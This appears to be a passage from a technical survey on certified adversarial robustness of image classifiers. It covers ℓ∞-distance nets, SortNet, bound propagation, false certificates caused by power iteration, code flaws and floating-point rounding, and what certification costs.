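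At small radii the conversion is tolerable. Prach and Lampert's largest AOL network certified 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 108/255, so it also certifies them at an L∞ radius of about 1.9/255. That accuracy is only a few points below that of the first competitive networks designed for L∞. At larger radii the conversion fails. In their experiment with loss settings, the highest certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 was 30.8%, and that radius converts to an L∞ radius of only 4.6/255.

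Converting an L∞ certificate to an L2 certificate is no better. The L∞ size of a change never exceeds its L2 size, so a certified L∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees only an L2 radius of 8/255, less than a quarter of 36/255.

### Why ordinary layers do badly

We can avoid the loss from converting an L2 certificate by measuring the Lipschitz constant directly in the L∞ norm. The certified radius is then margin/(2L), as derived earlier, with no factor of √d. A network that is 1-Lipschitz in this norm needs a margin of just over 16/255, or about 0.063, to certify a radius of 8/255. It is difficult to build such a network with margins that large.

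The L∞ Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its weight matrix. An attacker can raise every input with a positive weight by ρ and lower every input with a negative weight by ρ, which moves the output by ρ times that sum. To keep the constant at 1, the absolute weights of each neuron must sum to at most 1. If a neuron weights 3,072 inputs equally, each weight can be at most 1/3,072, so changing one input from 0 to 1 barely changes the output.

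More layers do not solve this problem, as the logical OR of d binary inputs illustrates. The correct answer is "yes" if any input is 1 and "no" otherwise. For each neuron, we can measure how much its value changes when input i alone switches from 0 to 1, then sum the absolute changes over all d inputs.

1. In the first layer, each change is at most the absolute weight on that input, so the total is at most 1.
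2. An activation function with Lipschitz constant 1, applied to each neuron separately, cannot enlarge any of the changes.
3. A neuron in the next layer combines such values with absolute weights that sum to at most 1, so its own total is also at most 1.

The same limit therefore holds in every layer, including for the logits. The gap between the "yes" and "no" logits has a total of at most 2, so at least one input changes the gap by no more than 2/d. That change has to take the gap from negative to positive. On one side of the switch the margin is then at most 1/d, and the certified radius is at most

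1/(2d).

With 3,072 inputs this is 1/6,144, even though any two different input vectors to the OR function are 1 apart in L∞. A classifier that gives each input vector the label of its nearest example would certify a radius of 1/2.

Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit for every non-constant Boolean function whose value depends only on how many inputs are 1. It holds for networks of any size and for any 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on each neuron separately. The theorem concerns specially constructed datasets, but the researchers point out that the pixels in MNIST digits are almost all black or white.

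### The ℓ∞-distance neuron

A year before this theorem, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, had already abandoned the weighted sum. Their neuron outputs the L∞ distance between its input x and its weights w, plus a constant b:

u(x) = max over i of |x_i − w_i| + b.

Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), the weights are (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) and b is −0.1. The absolute differences between inputs and weights are 0.4, 0.5 and 0, so the neuron outputs 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. An attacker who may change each input by up to 0.05 can increase the output most by raising the second input to 0.95. The largest difference is then 0.55 and the output is 0.45, an increase of 0.05.

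The neuron is 1-Lipschitz for any weights. If no input changes by more than ρ, then no difference |x_i − w_i| changes by more than ρ, and neither does the largest of them. The same holds for every neuron in every layer, so no logit changes by more than ρ. Unlike a weighted sum, the neuron does not need smaller weights to stay 1-Lipschitz when it has more inputs.

A network of these neurons is called an ℓ∞-distance net. It needs no separate activation function, because the distance is already nonlinear. A smaller distance means a closer match, so Zhang and colleagues negate the last layer's outputs to obtain the logits. They prove that these networks can approximate any function that is 1-Lipschitz in L∞ on a bounded region, using layers only two neurons wider than the input.

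### Training with a finite p

The maximum that limits the Lipschitz constant also makes training difficult. In the example, only the second difference determines the output, so the gradient is 1 for the second input, −1 for the second weight and zero for all other inputs and weights. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network directly with these gradients, fewer than 1% of its parameters changed in an epoch.

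They therefore replace the L∞ distance during training with the Lp distance, the p-th root of the sum of |x_i − w_i|^p. With p = 8, the example's distance is 0.510 instead of 0.5. The gradient has size 0.873 for the second input and 0.183 for the first, so training can adjust both weights. They start at p = 8, raise p exponentially to 1,000, and use the exact L∞ distance for the last epochs.

Initializing most layers to copy their input makes deep networks easier to train, and adapting weight decay to the current value of p also helps. The researchers only subtract the mean instead of using full batch normalization, because rescaling the values would change the Lipschitz constant. The table shows how these choices affected a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

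| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact L∞ gradients throughout | 28.2% | 7.0% |
| Rising p | 55.6% | 32.6% |
| Rising p, copying initialization | 56.2% | 32.7% |
| Both, with ordinary weight decay | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| Both, with adapted weight decay | 56.8% | 33.3% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the rising p. Replacing the last layer with a small conventional network raised certified accuracy to 35.4% but lowered clean accuracy to 50.8%. The hybrid's certificate is more complicated because the distance layers guarantee that each feature changes by at most ε, and bound propagation must check the conventional layers for all features within that range.

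### Combining cross-entropy with a clipped hinge

The results were much weaker than distance nets can achieve in principle. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) proves that a two-layer distance net can certify a whole training set at radius r if images with different labels are more than 2r apart. Each hidden neuron measures the distance from the input to one training image, and the second layer sets each class's logit to minus the distance to the nearest training image of that class. On CIFAR-10, r is about 0.106, or 27/255, so the architecture allows certification of the whole training set at 8/255. As with Leino and colleagues' nearest-neighbour construction, the theorem does not guarantee accuracy on new images.

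The researchers trace the problem to the hinge loss. The original training used a target margin of θ = 80/255, five times the 16/255 needed to certify a radius of 8/255, but only 1.6% of the training images reached it. After 4,000 epochs, the share was still below 2.5%. Because nearly every image fell short of the target, the hinge loss only maximized the average margin, as described earlier. Lowering θ reduced certified accuracy, even on the training images.

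The reason is that p rises during training. With a finite p, a layer with d inputs can have an L∞ Lipschitz constant as large as d^(1/p). In the example at p = 8, the two gradient magnitudes sum to 1.056, so the neuron is no longer quite 1-Lipschitz. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the bound is about 568, and the researchers estimated constants averaging about 124 over the test images. At that average, a margin of 80/255 certifies robustness to a change of only a third of a brightness level, yet the hinge loss is already zero. The margins shrink later as p rises, but by then the gradients are sparse and training can't easily recover.

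Their new loss for an image is

λ · CrossEntropy(s · logits) + min(1, max(0, 1 − margin/θ)).

The learnable factor s is the inverse of the temperature t. Cross-entropy has no cut-off, so it keeps enlarging the margins early in training, when the Lipschitz constant is large. The weight λ on the cross-entropy term falls from 0.1 to 0.0005 as p rises, and is zero for the last 50 of 1,300 epochs.

The other term is a clipped hinge loss. At 8/255 the researchers set θ to 48/255, which corresponds to a training radius of 24/255. An image with a margin of 16/255 has a clipped hinge loss of 0.67, and one with a margin of 48/255 has a loss of zero. Every misclassified image has a loss of 1, however wrong the prediction is, so this term has zero gradient on such images. The researchers argue that these images have little chance of becoming robust late in training, when the gradients are sparse.

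On the same architecture, certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 33.3% to 40.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 56.8% to 54.3%. At 16/255, certified accuracy rose from 19.3% to 29.0%. The new recipe also uses a higher learning rate and drops the adapted weight decay, so the loss may not account for the whole gain. In an ablation, however, both terms of the loss were crucial for certified accuracy, and letting λ decay improved the results further and made training more stable.

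The exact settings matter less, since certified accuracy stayed above 39% for every θ between 40/255 and 64/255 and for all 20 tested combinations of starting and final λ. The highest certified accuracy on the training set was also 10 points higher than with the hinge loss, which supports the researchers' view that the hinge loss underfit the training data.

### Sorting and Boolean functions

A distance neuron has an advantage over a weighted sum in computing the OR function. If all the inputs lie between 0 and 1, a distance neuron with every weight and the constant b set to −1 outputs the largest input, which is 0 when every input is 0 and 1 when any input is 1. Subtracting 1/2 gives a 1-Lipschitz score that certifies a radius of 1/2 at every point with binary inputs, no matter how many inputs there are.

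The maximum is an order statistic, meaning the k-th largest of a set of numbers, with k = 1. Every order statistic is 1-Lipschitz in L∞. If no number changes by more than ρ, the k largest numbers all stay at or above the old k-th largest value minus ρ, so the k-th largest falls by at most ρ. Swapping the old and new numbers in this argument shows that it also rises by at most ρ.

Zhang and colleagues prove that networks that alternate weighted sums with activations applied to each neuron separately cannot approximate these functions. For d inputs between 0 and 1, the worst error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2d), whatever the network's size. A constant output of 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2, so with many inputs even the best such network is hardly better than that constant. But two layers of distance neurons can represent any order statistic on a bounded region and any Boolean function.

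This theorem shows that the restriction on the weights is enough to cause the weakness of earlier networks. Anil, Lucas and Grosse had attributed the weakness to activation functions such as ReLU, whose flat regions weaken the gradient. But the limit also applies to the absolute value |x|, which has a slope of size 1 everywhere except at zero.

MaxMin can avoid the limit because it compares its inputs, but only in pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove that a MaxMin network needs more than log₂ d layers to approximate an order statistic of d inputs, however wide the layers are. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it needs at least 11 layers, while earlier L∞ networks with MaxMin had at most four. They also prove that the depth must grow in proportion to d for the network to represent every Boolean function. The proof reduces the network to a circuit of two-input logic gates, because the weights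 contribute nothing to representing Boolean functions. Such a circuit has too few gates for most functions unless it is very deep.

The MNIST results fit this account. At an L∞ radius of 0.3, a MaxMin network had 97.0% clean accuracy but certified only 2.0% of the images, while the original distance net certified 92.6%. Some of this difference may come from network size, because the MaxMin network used 2.9 million operations per image and the distance net used 82.7 million.

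The impossibility proofs do not apply under L2, so they don't contradict MaxMin's success there. They also assume that every layer is 1-Lipschitz by itself. Zhang and colleagues note that an ordinary network could avoid these limits with a more careful bound on its overall Lipschitz constant, but certification would be slower.

### SortNet

SortNet, the architecture that Zhang and colleagues built on these results, uses all the order statistics instead of only the maximum. Each neuron adds a constant to every input, applies an activation function such as the absolute value, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and takes a weighted sum. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the neuron is 1-Lipschitz. With all the weight on the largest value, it becomes a distance neuron. SortNet can also represent any GroupSort network on a bounded region.

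Sorting thousands of values for every neuron is slow. The researchers therefore fix the weights as

(1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ², …

where ρ is now a setting between 0 and 1. Training can then estimate the weighted sum without sorting. It keeps each value with probability 1 − ρ, replaces the others with zero, and takes the maximum. The largest value determines the result with probability 1 − ρ. The second largest does so only if the largest is dropped and it is kept, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ. On average the maximum therefore equals the weighted sum.

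For the sizes 0.5, 0.4 and 0 from the earlier example and ρ = 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.25 · 0.4 = 0.35, whereas a distance neuron would give 0.5. Zhang and colleagues add that the random omissions resemble dropout and may reduce overfitting.

### Accuracy compared with interval bound propagation

The main alternative under L∞ is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues made practical for training in 2018. It tracks a lower and an upper limit for every value in an ordinary network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a linear layer. If the input ranges have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the output ranges have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU, IBP applies the function to both limits.

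A layer multiplies the largest half-width by at most its L∞ constant, which is the largest absolute row sum of its weights. IBP bounds are therefore never looser than those from the product of the layers' constants. They can be much tighter, because a ReLU maps any range that lies below zero to exactly zero. IBP also allows rows with large sums, which the 1-Lipschitz design does not.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results that Zhang and colleagues compiled in 2022, with a separate network for each radius. CROWN-IBP tightens IBP with linear bounds during training. COLT combines adversarial training with a slow exact solver.

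| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2018 | 61.5% | 44.8% | 51.0% | 29.2% |
| IBP with improved training, 2021 | 66.8% | 52.9% | 48.9% | 35.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, 2020 | 71.5% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 33.1% |
| COLT, 2020 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 27.5% |
| Distance net, hinge loss | 60.3% | 50.9% | 56.8% | 33.3% |
| Distance net, combined loss | 60.6% | 54.1% | 54.3% | 40.1% |
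| SortNet | 66.0% | 56.7% | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| SortNet with a conventional head | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.1% | 40.0% |

At 8/255, SortNet has higher clean and certified accuracy than every bound-propagation method in the table. The distance net with the combined loss is only 0.3 points behind SortNet, so sorting accounts for little of this lead. Sorting adds more at 2/255, but there COLT is ahead of SortNet by 12 points in clean accuracy and almost 4 in certified accuracy.

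Certified accuracy is much lower on datasets with many classes. The next table shows results at a radius of 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet and on ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Method | Clean, Tiny ImageNet | Certified, Tiny ImageNet | Clean, ImageNet 64 × 64 | Certified, ImageNet 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2018 | 26.5% | 14.9% | 16.0% | 6.1% |
| IBP with improved training, 2021 | 25.7% | 17.6% | – | – |
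| CROWN-IBP, faster version | 27.8% | 15.9% | 16.2% | 8.7% |
| Distance net, combined loss | 12.6% | 11.0% | – | – |
| Large SortNet with a conventional head | 25.7% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 9.5% |

SortNet has the highest certified accuracy on both datasets, by less than one percentage point. The combined loss works very well on CIFAR-10 but poorly with 200 classes, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it does not suit datasets with many classes.

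### Developments up to 2026

Later methods kept IBP but stopped requiring the training loss to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because a separate verifier produces the certificate after training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes two of the leading methods. SABR uses an attack to find a damaging perturbation and propagates only a small box around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss on an attacked image.

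Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method across the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, rather than for one published setting. Most methods improved on their published results, which suggests that earlier papers had often tuned them too little. SABR was generally better at high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certificates. With all the methods well tuned, recent progress was far smaller than papers had claimed, especially at larger radii.

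SortNet's 2022 ranking is therefore weak evidence of its 2026 ranking at 2/255, where COLT already had better results. Its five-point lead over IBP at 8/255 is more likely to have lasted, since later methods gained less at large radii. But Kaulen and colleagues compare IBP-based methods with one another, so their results do not settle how SortNet ranks now. SortNet might also improve with the same careful tuning.

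Research on L∞ certificates has mostly followed IBP, which the 2026 distillation paper describes as the core of all recent leading methods for certified training. The certificates reported for newer 1-Lipschitz networks, such as BRONet and LipNeXt, are for L2 perturbations. It is unclear whether anyone has substantially developed SortNet since 2022. The SortNet paper left convolutional versions and learnable values of ρ as open problems, so its results come from fully connected networks, whose architecture does not account for how pixels are arranged.

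Randomized smoothing has not filled the gap. Its L∞ radii shrink roughly as 1/√d with input dimension d. Zhang and colleagues list smoothed classifiers that certify 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 but at most 25.2% at 8/255. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes small L∞ radii as a theoretical limitation of the approach.

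## When a certificate is wrong or says less than it seems

The proof behind a certificate assumes that the Lipschitz bound is at least as large as the true constant and that the program does its arithmetic exactly. If either assumption fails, the program can report a radius within which an attacker can still change the prediction. Even a correct certificate covers only perturbations no larger than that radius in the chosen norm, and a deployed system may face larger or different ones.

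### Spectral norms that come out too small

Many of the methods described so far estimate spectral norms with power iteration. The estimate approaches the norm from below, because it measures how much the matrix stretches one vector, and no vector stretches by more than the spectral norm. If the iteration stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large. Brau and colleagues consider this a concern with the design of several certification methods, separate from any coding mistake.

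A certified radius can be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary, as it is for a two-class network with logits 3x₁ and 2x₂. The network's weight matrix is diagonal with entries 3 and 2, so its spectral norm is 3. At the input (1, 1) the logits are 3 and 2, the margin is 1, and the √2 formula gives a radius of about 0.236. Because the network is linear, we can compute the exact distance, which is 1/√13, or about 0.277.

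Suppose the power method starts from the vector (0.1, 1), which points mostly in the direction that the matrix stretches less. Each step multiplies the first coordinate by 9 and the second by 4, apart from rescaling. The table compares the results with those of Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

| Steps | Power method, estimate of L | Resulting radius | Gram iteration, bound on L | Resulting radius |
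|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.012 | 0.351 | 3.606 | 0.196 |
| 1 | 2.059 | 0.343 | 3.138 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 2.241 | 0.316 | 3.014 | 0.235 |
| 3 | 2.612 | 0.271 | 3.000 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 2.888 | 0.245 | 3.000 | 0.236 |
| 5 | 2.976 | 0.238 | 3.000 | 0.236 |

The power method's first three radii are larger than the distance to the boundary, so they are false certificates. Any of them would certify the input at 72/255 (about 0.282), although a perturbation of 0.28 can change the prediction. The first step raises the estimate by only 2%, so a program that stops when the estimate seems to settle might stop there. If the program started from the vector (0, 1), the estimate would stay at 2 no matter how many steps it took.

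Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the matrix M with MᵀM at every step, which squares each singular value. After n steps, the program computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and takes its square root n times to undo the squaring. The result is an upper bound because the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm. In the example, one step gives a matrix with entries 9 and 4 and a Frobenius norm of √97, or 9.85, whose square root is 3.138. The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum. If the program stops early, the certificate is still valid but smaller than necessary.

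The disadvantage of Gram iteration is that each step multiplies two whole matrices, while a step of the power method multiplies a vector by a matrix and its transpose. For a square layer of width 512, a Gram step takes about 256 times as many multiplications. That is a lot of computation if training has to repeat it at every update, but a certifier needs to run Gram iteration only once, after training.

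### Flaws in the GloRo reference code

Even when the method is correct, errors in the code can make a certificate wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three flaws in the program that Leino and colleagues released with their globally robust networks.

The first problem is in the power method. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing the vector by it. This is harmless for vectors of ordinary length, but when the weights are small, the added amount can exceed the length, and the estimate is too low. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the code's estimate was about 6% below the true constant.

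The error can be much larger. Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy with no robustness training. They then shrank one layer's weights and enlarged the next layer's by the same factor, which left the true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. The code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, whereas Leino and colleagues' network trained for that radius had reached 62.8%. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images. Since the test set has 10,000 images, at least 86.8% of the certificates were false. Brau and colleagues write that the share of adversarial examples was greater than 98.42%, but it was smaller according to the original figures.

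The second flaw is in how the code handles ties. When computing the ⊥ logit, it leaves out every class whose logit equals the largest one, instead of only the predicted class. If all the logits are equal, no rival class remains, and the code certifies the prediction at any radius. The certified radius should be zero, because such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 by searching for an all-zero output.

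The third flaw comes from rounding. When the weights were near 10⁻³⁸, about the smallest the number format can store at full precision, the code computed Lipschitz constants of zero and certified everything.

All three cases involve unusual weights or specially constructed inputs, so they matter most when someone downloads a network from an untrusted source or lets strangers choose its inputs. They don't show that the published accuracies of globally robust networks are wrong. Tobler and colleagues consider the code good enough for training but recommend a verified certifier for safety-critical use.

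### The verified certifier

They wrote such a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool that checks proofs about the code. The theorem they proved concerns the program itself. If it certifies an output at radius ε, no perturbation of size ε or less can change the prediction for any input that produces this output. The program works in three steps:

1. It bounds the spectral norm of every layer except the last by Gram iteration.
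2. It combines these bounds with the last layer's weights into a class-pair bound for every pair of classes.
3. For each prediction, it checks that the top logit leads every other by more than the class-pair bound times ε.

The program calculates with exact fractions. To keep them from growing too long, it truncates them to 16 decimal places during Gram iteration and adds a bound on the resulting error to the norm. It computes square roots with Heron's method, which starts above the root and never falls below it. The proof assumes a few standard facts without proving them, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two properties of matrix norms.

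Tobler and colleagues tested the certifier on networks they trained with Leino and colleagues' method. The last column shows how much lower the verified program's certified accuracy is than the original code's.

| Dataset | Radius | Time to compute the bounds | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 98.4% | 95.40% | 0.01 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 89.1% | 79.54% | 0.03 |
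| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 19 hours | 57.7% | 35.95% | 0.22 |

After that, each prediction took about 8 milliseconds to certify on a laptop. The 19 hours are due mainly to the larger images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3.9 times as many values as a Fashion MNIST image, and the work of multiplying two square matrices grows with the cube of their width, so we would expect a factor of about 60, close to the measured factor of 57.

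Verification itself therefore caused almost no loss of certified accuracy. A much larger loss came from the program's restriction to fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Leino and colleagues' convolutional network, by comparison, reached 58.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about the same radius.

### Rounding while the network runs

Exact fractions remove rounding errors from the certifier but not from the network. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits. The common float32 format keeps 24, so it stores numbers near one million only to the nearest sixteenth. Tobler and colleagues did not address the network's rounding errors, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that these errors can make even the verified program's certificates false.

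Certificates are not always conservative enough to absorb such small errors. Murray searched close to the decision boundaries of the three networks in the table and found pairs of inputs that the network classified differently, although the program had certified one of them at a radius that included the other. With float32, these radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. With float16, which keeps 11 binary digits, they reached 0.009. At the ordinary test radii, a search over real test images found no false certificate for any of the three networks.

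The result changed when Murray assumed an attacker who controls the weights. He added a very large constant to the values in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect at the output. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In float32, the large values leave rounding errors that the subtraction does not remove. The altered MNIST network kept 98.33% accuracy. The verified program still certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3, but 24 of those certificates were false. The same change produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST (2.5% of those issued) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%).

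A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve this problem. Two almost identical inputs can fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold, and their outputs then differ by a whole rounding step however close the inputs are. A network running in floating point therefore has no useful Lipschitz constant of its own. Murray keeps the constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately. The prediction is certified against a rival class when

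computed gap − L · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where L is the class-pair bound. E₁ limits the rounding error in the gap at the given input, and E₂ limits it at every input within ε. For example, if the gap is 0.25 and L · ε is 0.20, the two errors together must stay below 0.05.

The method computes E₁ and E₂ layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm, and it adds its own error, which grows with the size of the values it handles. The method also checks that no value can exceed the largest number the format can store. Murray's certifier rejected every certificate that his searches had refuted. In the altered networks, the large constants that cause the rounding errors also make the error bounds large.

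The new check reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. Most of the drop there disappeared after Murray compared the network's values with those from a float64 run and used the measured differences to tighten the bounds. He also ran Gram iteration in float64 while tracking its rounding error, which was orders of magnitude faster than using exact fractions. Murray proved the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it is not verified.

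### Training in bfloat16

Rounding error matters more in low-precision formats. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, which keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so a single rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. Brau and colleagues observe that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic throughout the pipeline, not only in the certification step.

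The first risk is that the weight matrices are no longer exactly orthogonal. LipNeXt updates them with a truncated series for the matrix exponential, and the small errors accumulate. Hu and colleagues replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch, but storing the result in a low-precision format rounds it again. A network with 32 blocks applies 96 such matrices. If each had a spectral norm of 1.001 instead of 1, the product bound would be 1.10, and every radius computed with L = 1 would be about 10% too large. Upper bounds on the norms of the stored matrices would show how large this error could be, whatever precision the training used.

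The second risk arises if the network also runs in bfloat16 when it is certified. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of 0.20 for a radius of 36/255, but bfloat16 stores numbers between 4 and 8 in steps of 0.031, so the error from rounding two logits of that size can be a noticeable fraction of the margin. Murray's error bounds would not help much here, because they are useful only when a layer's width times the relative rounding error is far below 1. For LipNeXt's largest model, this product is about 23. The actual error is probably much smaller than that suggests, because graphics cards usually add up bfloat16 products in float32, but this does not prove that the error is small enough for the certificate to hold.

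### Changes that the norm does not measure well

A sound certificate still covers only perturbations inside its norm ball, and the L2 norm is a poor measure of how similar two images look. If a black image contains a white vertical line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moving the line sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels from one extreme to the other, an L2 distance of √40, or about 6.3. That is four times the MNIST radius of 1.58, yet a person would hardly notice the shift. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by adding 10/255 to every value changes it by an L2 distance of 2.2, more than twice the largest radius usually tested.

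*Position*, the 2025 paper on certified robustness and security by Cullen, Montague and colleagues, lists rotations and shifts among the attacks that norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover. An attacker also doesn't have to use the norm the defender chose. These certificates don't apply at all to other attacks, such as planting a hidden trigger during training or stealing the model.

### Certificates in deployed systems

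*Position* mainly argues that the people who run a system cannot use a certificate to tell whether someone has attacked an image. They see only the image that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. An adversarial image can also have a certificate, which then guarantees that small changes to the image won't change the wrong answer.

This is true, but the conclusion is weaker if we can limit the attacker's perturbation to ε. As with globally robust networks, a received image with a certified radius greater than ε must then get the same predicted label as the original. *Position* accepts that the guarantee holds under this limit. The disagreement is about whether the limit is realistic, since nothing forces an attacker to stop at 36/255.

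*Position* also warns that certificates can help attackers, because a certified radius shows them where not to search for adversarial examples. The paper recommends showing certificates only to trusted users. This gives limited protection for a Lipschitz certificate, because anyone who has the weights can compute the radius, and so can anyone who sees the logits and knows the Lipschitz constant.

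The broadest concern is that the word "guarantee" may lead people to neglect other security measures. *Position* considers two objections to this concern. The first is that even partial protection improves security. The paper agrees, but argues that this benefit may be lost if users become complacent. The second is that certificates are still research tools for specialists, who understand their limits. The paper answers that people without this background also take part in decisions about deployment. It does not measure how users react to certificates, so the size of this danger is unknown.

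One of its proposals is open, carefully audited code, modelled on software that protects privacy in databases. The Dafny certifier is a step towards this, though only for small networks.

### Checks before trusting a certified accuracy

A reader with access to the network and its code can check most of these points directly:

1. **The radius.** Find the norm and the scale of the pixel values. A radius of 0.5 means something different if the program rescales images before measuring it.
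2. **The count.** Make sure that the figure includes only correct predictions and covers the whole test set. Tobler and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had certificates for 46.12% of the test images, but its certified accuracy was 35.95%.
3. **The Lipschitz bound.** Recompute it from the final stored weights with a method that approaches from above. If the paper used the power method, look for the number of steps at test time and a test of convergence. For layers that are 1-Lipschitz by design, check that the stored matrices really have norms of at most 1.
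4. **The precision.** Find out which number format the network used during certification, and whether the deployed version uses the same one. Converting a network to a shorter format afterwards changes both its weights and its rounding errors.
5. **Simple test cases.** Run the certifier on a linear network, where the exact distance to the boundary is known, and on an input with tied logits, which should get no certificate. Then rescale two neighbouring layers in opposite directions and confirm that the radii stay the same.
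6. **An attack.** Attack the certified images at the reported radius. A single success refutes the certificate, as it would have done for thousands of images in the MNIST demonstration. A failed attack proves nothing, since Murray's false certificates at ordinary radii affected only a small share of images.
7. **The threat.** Ask what a real attacker could change. If the likely changes are shifts, lighting or a sticker on an object, a high certified accuracy in L2 says little about them.

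## What certification costs, against bound propagation and randomized smoothing

A global Lipschitz bound depends only on the weights, so a program can compute it once, before certifying any images. Each certificate then requires one forward pass, plus a subtraction and a division for each rival class. Bound propagation and randomized smoothing repeat most of their work for every image, but they place fewer restrictions on the network's design.

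### Work per certified image

Leino and colleagues timed four methods on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images at a radius of 36/255. All four used a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. Three ran on an RTX 3080 graphics card, while Wong and colleagues' bound propagation needed a Titan RTX for software reasons.

| Method | Work for each image | Time for the test set | Memory per image |
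|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | one forward pass | 0.4 seconds | 1.8 MB |
| BCP | ranges for every unit, then a local bound | 5.8 seconds | 19.1 MB |
| Wong and colleagues | bounds from a relaxed optimization problem | 42 minutes | 1,437.5 MB |
| Randomized smoothing | up to 100,000 noisy passes | 10.2 hours | 19.8 MB |

Smoothing took about 92,000 times as long as GloRo. That ratio is close to the number of noisy passes, so these passes account for nearly all of smoothing's running time. The times are averages over large batches. GloRo averaged 0.04 milliseconds per certificate, but certifying one image alone would take longer because it would not use the graphics card's full capacity.

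Interval bound propagation takes only about two forward passes, one for the midpoints of its ranges and one for their half-widths, but its bounds are usually too loose to be useful unless the network was trained to tighten them. Tighter methods need more computation, and complete verification, which always ends in a proof or a counterexample, is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Brau and colleagues judge even the newer verifiers, which solve a relaxed problem, too slow for soft real-time systems.

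Most bound-propagation methods also check only whether a prediction is robust at one given radius. To find the largest radius a verifier can prove, we have to run it repeatedly, halving the remaining range each time. Eight runs narrow the range from 0 to 1 to a width of about 1/255. Lipschitz certificates and randomized smoothing return a radius directly.

### Training costs

Lipschitz-based certification takes little time per image, but training takes longer. Leino and colleagues' GloRo Net for CIFAR-10 took about 89 minutes longer to train than an ordinary network. Randomized smoothing takes 3.7 seconds to certify each image on the same GPU. If the base network for smoothing trains as quickly as an ordinary one, the GloRo Net makes up for its extra training time after about 1,400 certified images.

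Part of GloRo's extra time goes to power iteration, while the extra time for networks with orthogonal layers goes to building orthogonal matrices. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) separates the computation a layer does on its input from the computation it does on its weights. The computation on the weights doesn't depend on the image, so a program can do it once after training and store the result.

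Their formulas show how much the designs differ. Take a layer with 256 channels and 3 × 3 filters, training on batches of 256 images. Relative to an ordinary convolution of the whole batch, the work on the weights adds approximately

- 1% for AOL, which rescales the weights, if the feature maps are 32 × 32
- 11% for Cayley layers, which invert one matrix for every frequency of the image
- 440% for LOT, which runs ten steps of Newton's method for every frequency.

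These figures include only the leading terms and leave out the extra computation for complex numbers, which Cayley and LOT layers need because they work on the image's Fourier transform. The last two percentages grow in proportion to the number of channels.

Storing the weights does not help every design. SOC, the layer in Singla and colleagues' networks, applies a series of repeated convolutions to the image features themselves, using 5 terms of the series in training and 12 at test time. Its certificates still need only a single pass, but that pass takes several times as much computation as an ordinary one. BCOP, the layer in Li and colleagues' 2019 networks, instead orthogonalizes its weights with an iterative algorithm. According to the technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), three iterations are often enough in training, while inference uses more, for example 15.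 These extra iterations run only once, because the resulting weights can be stored.

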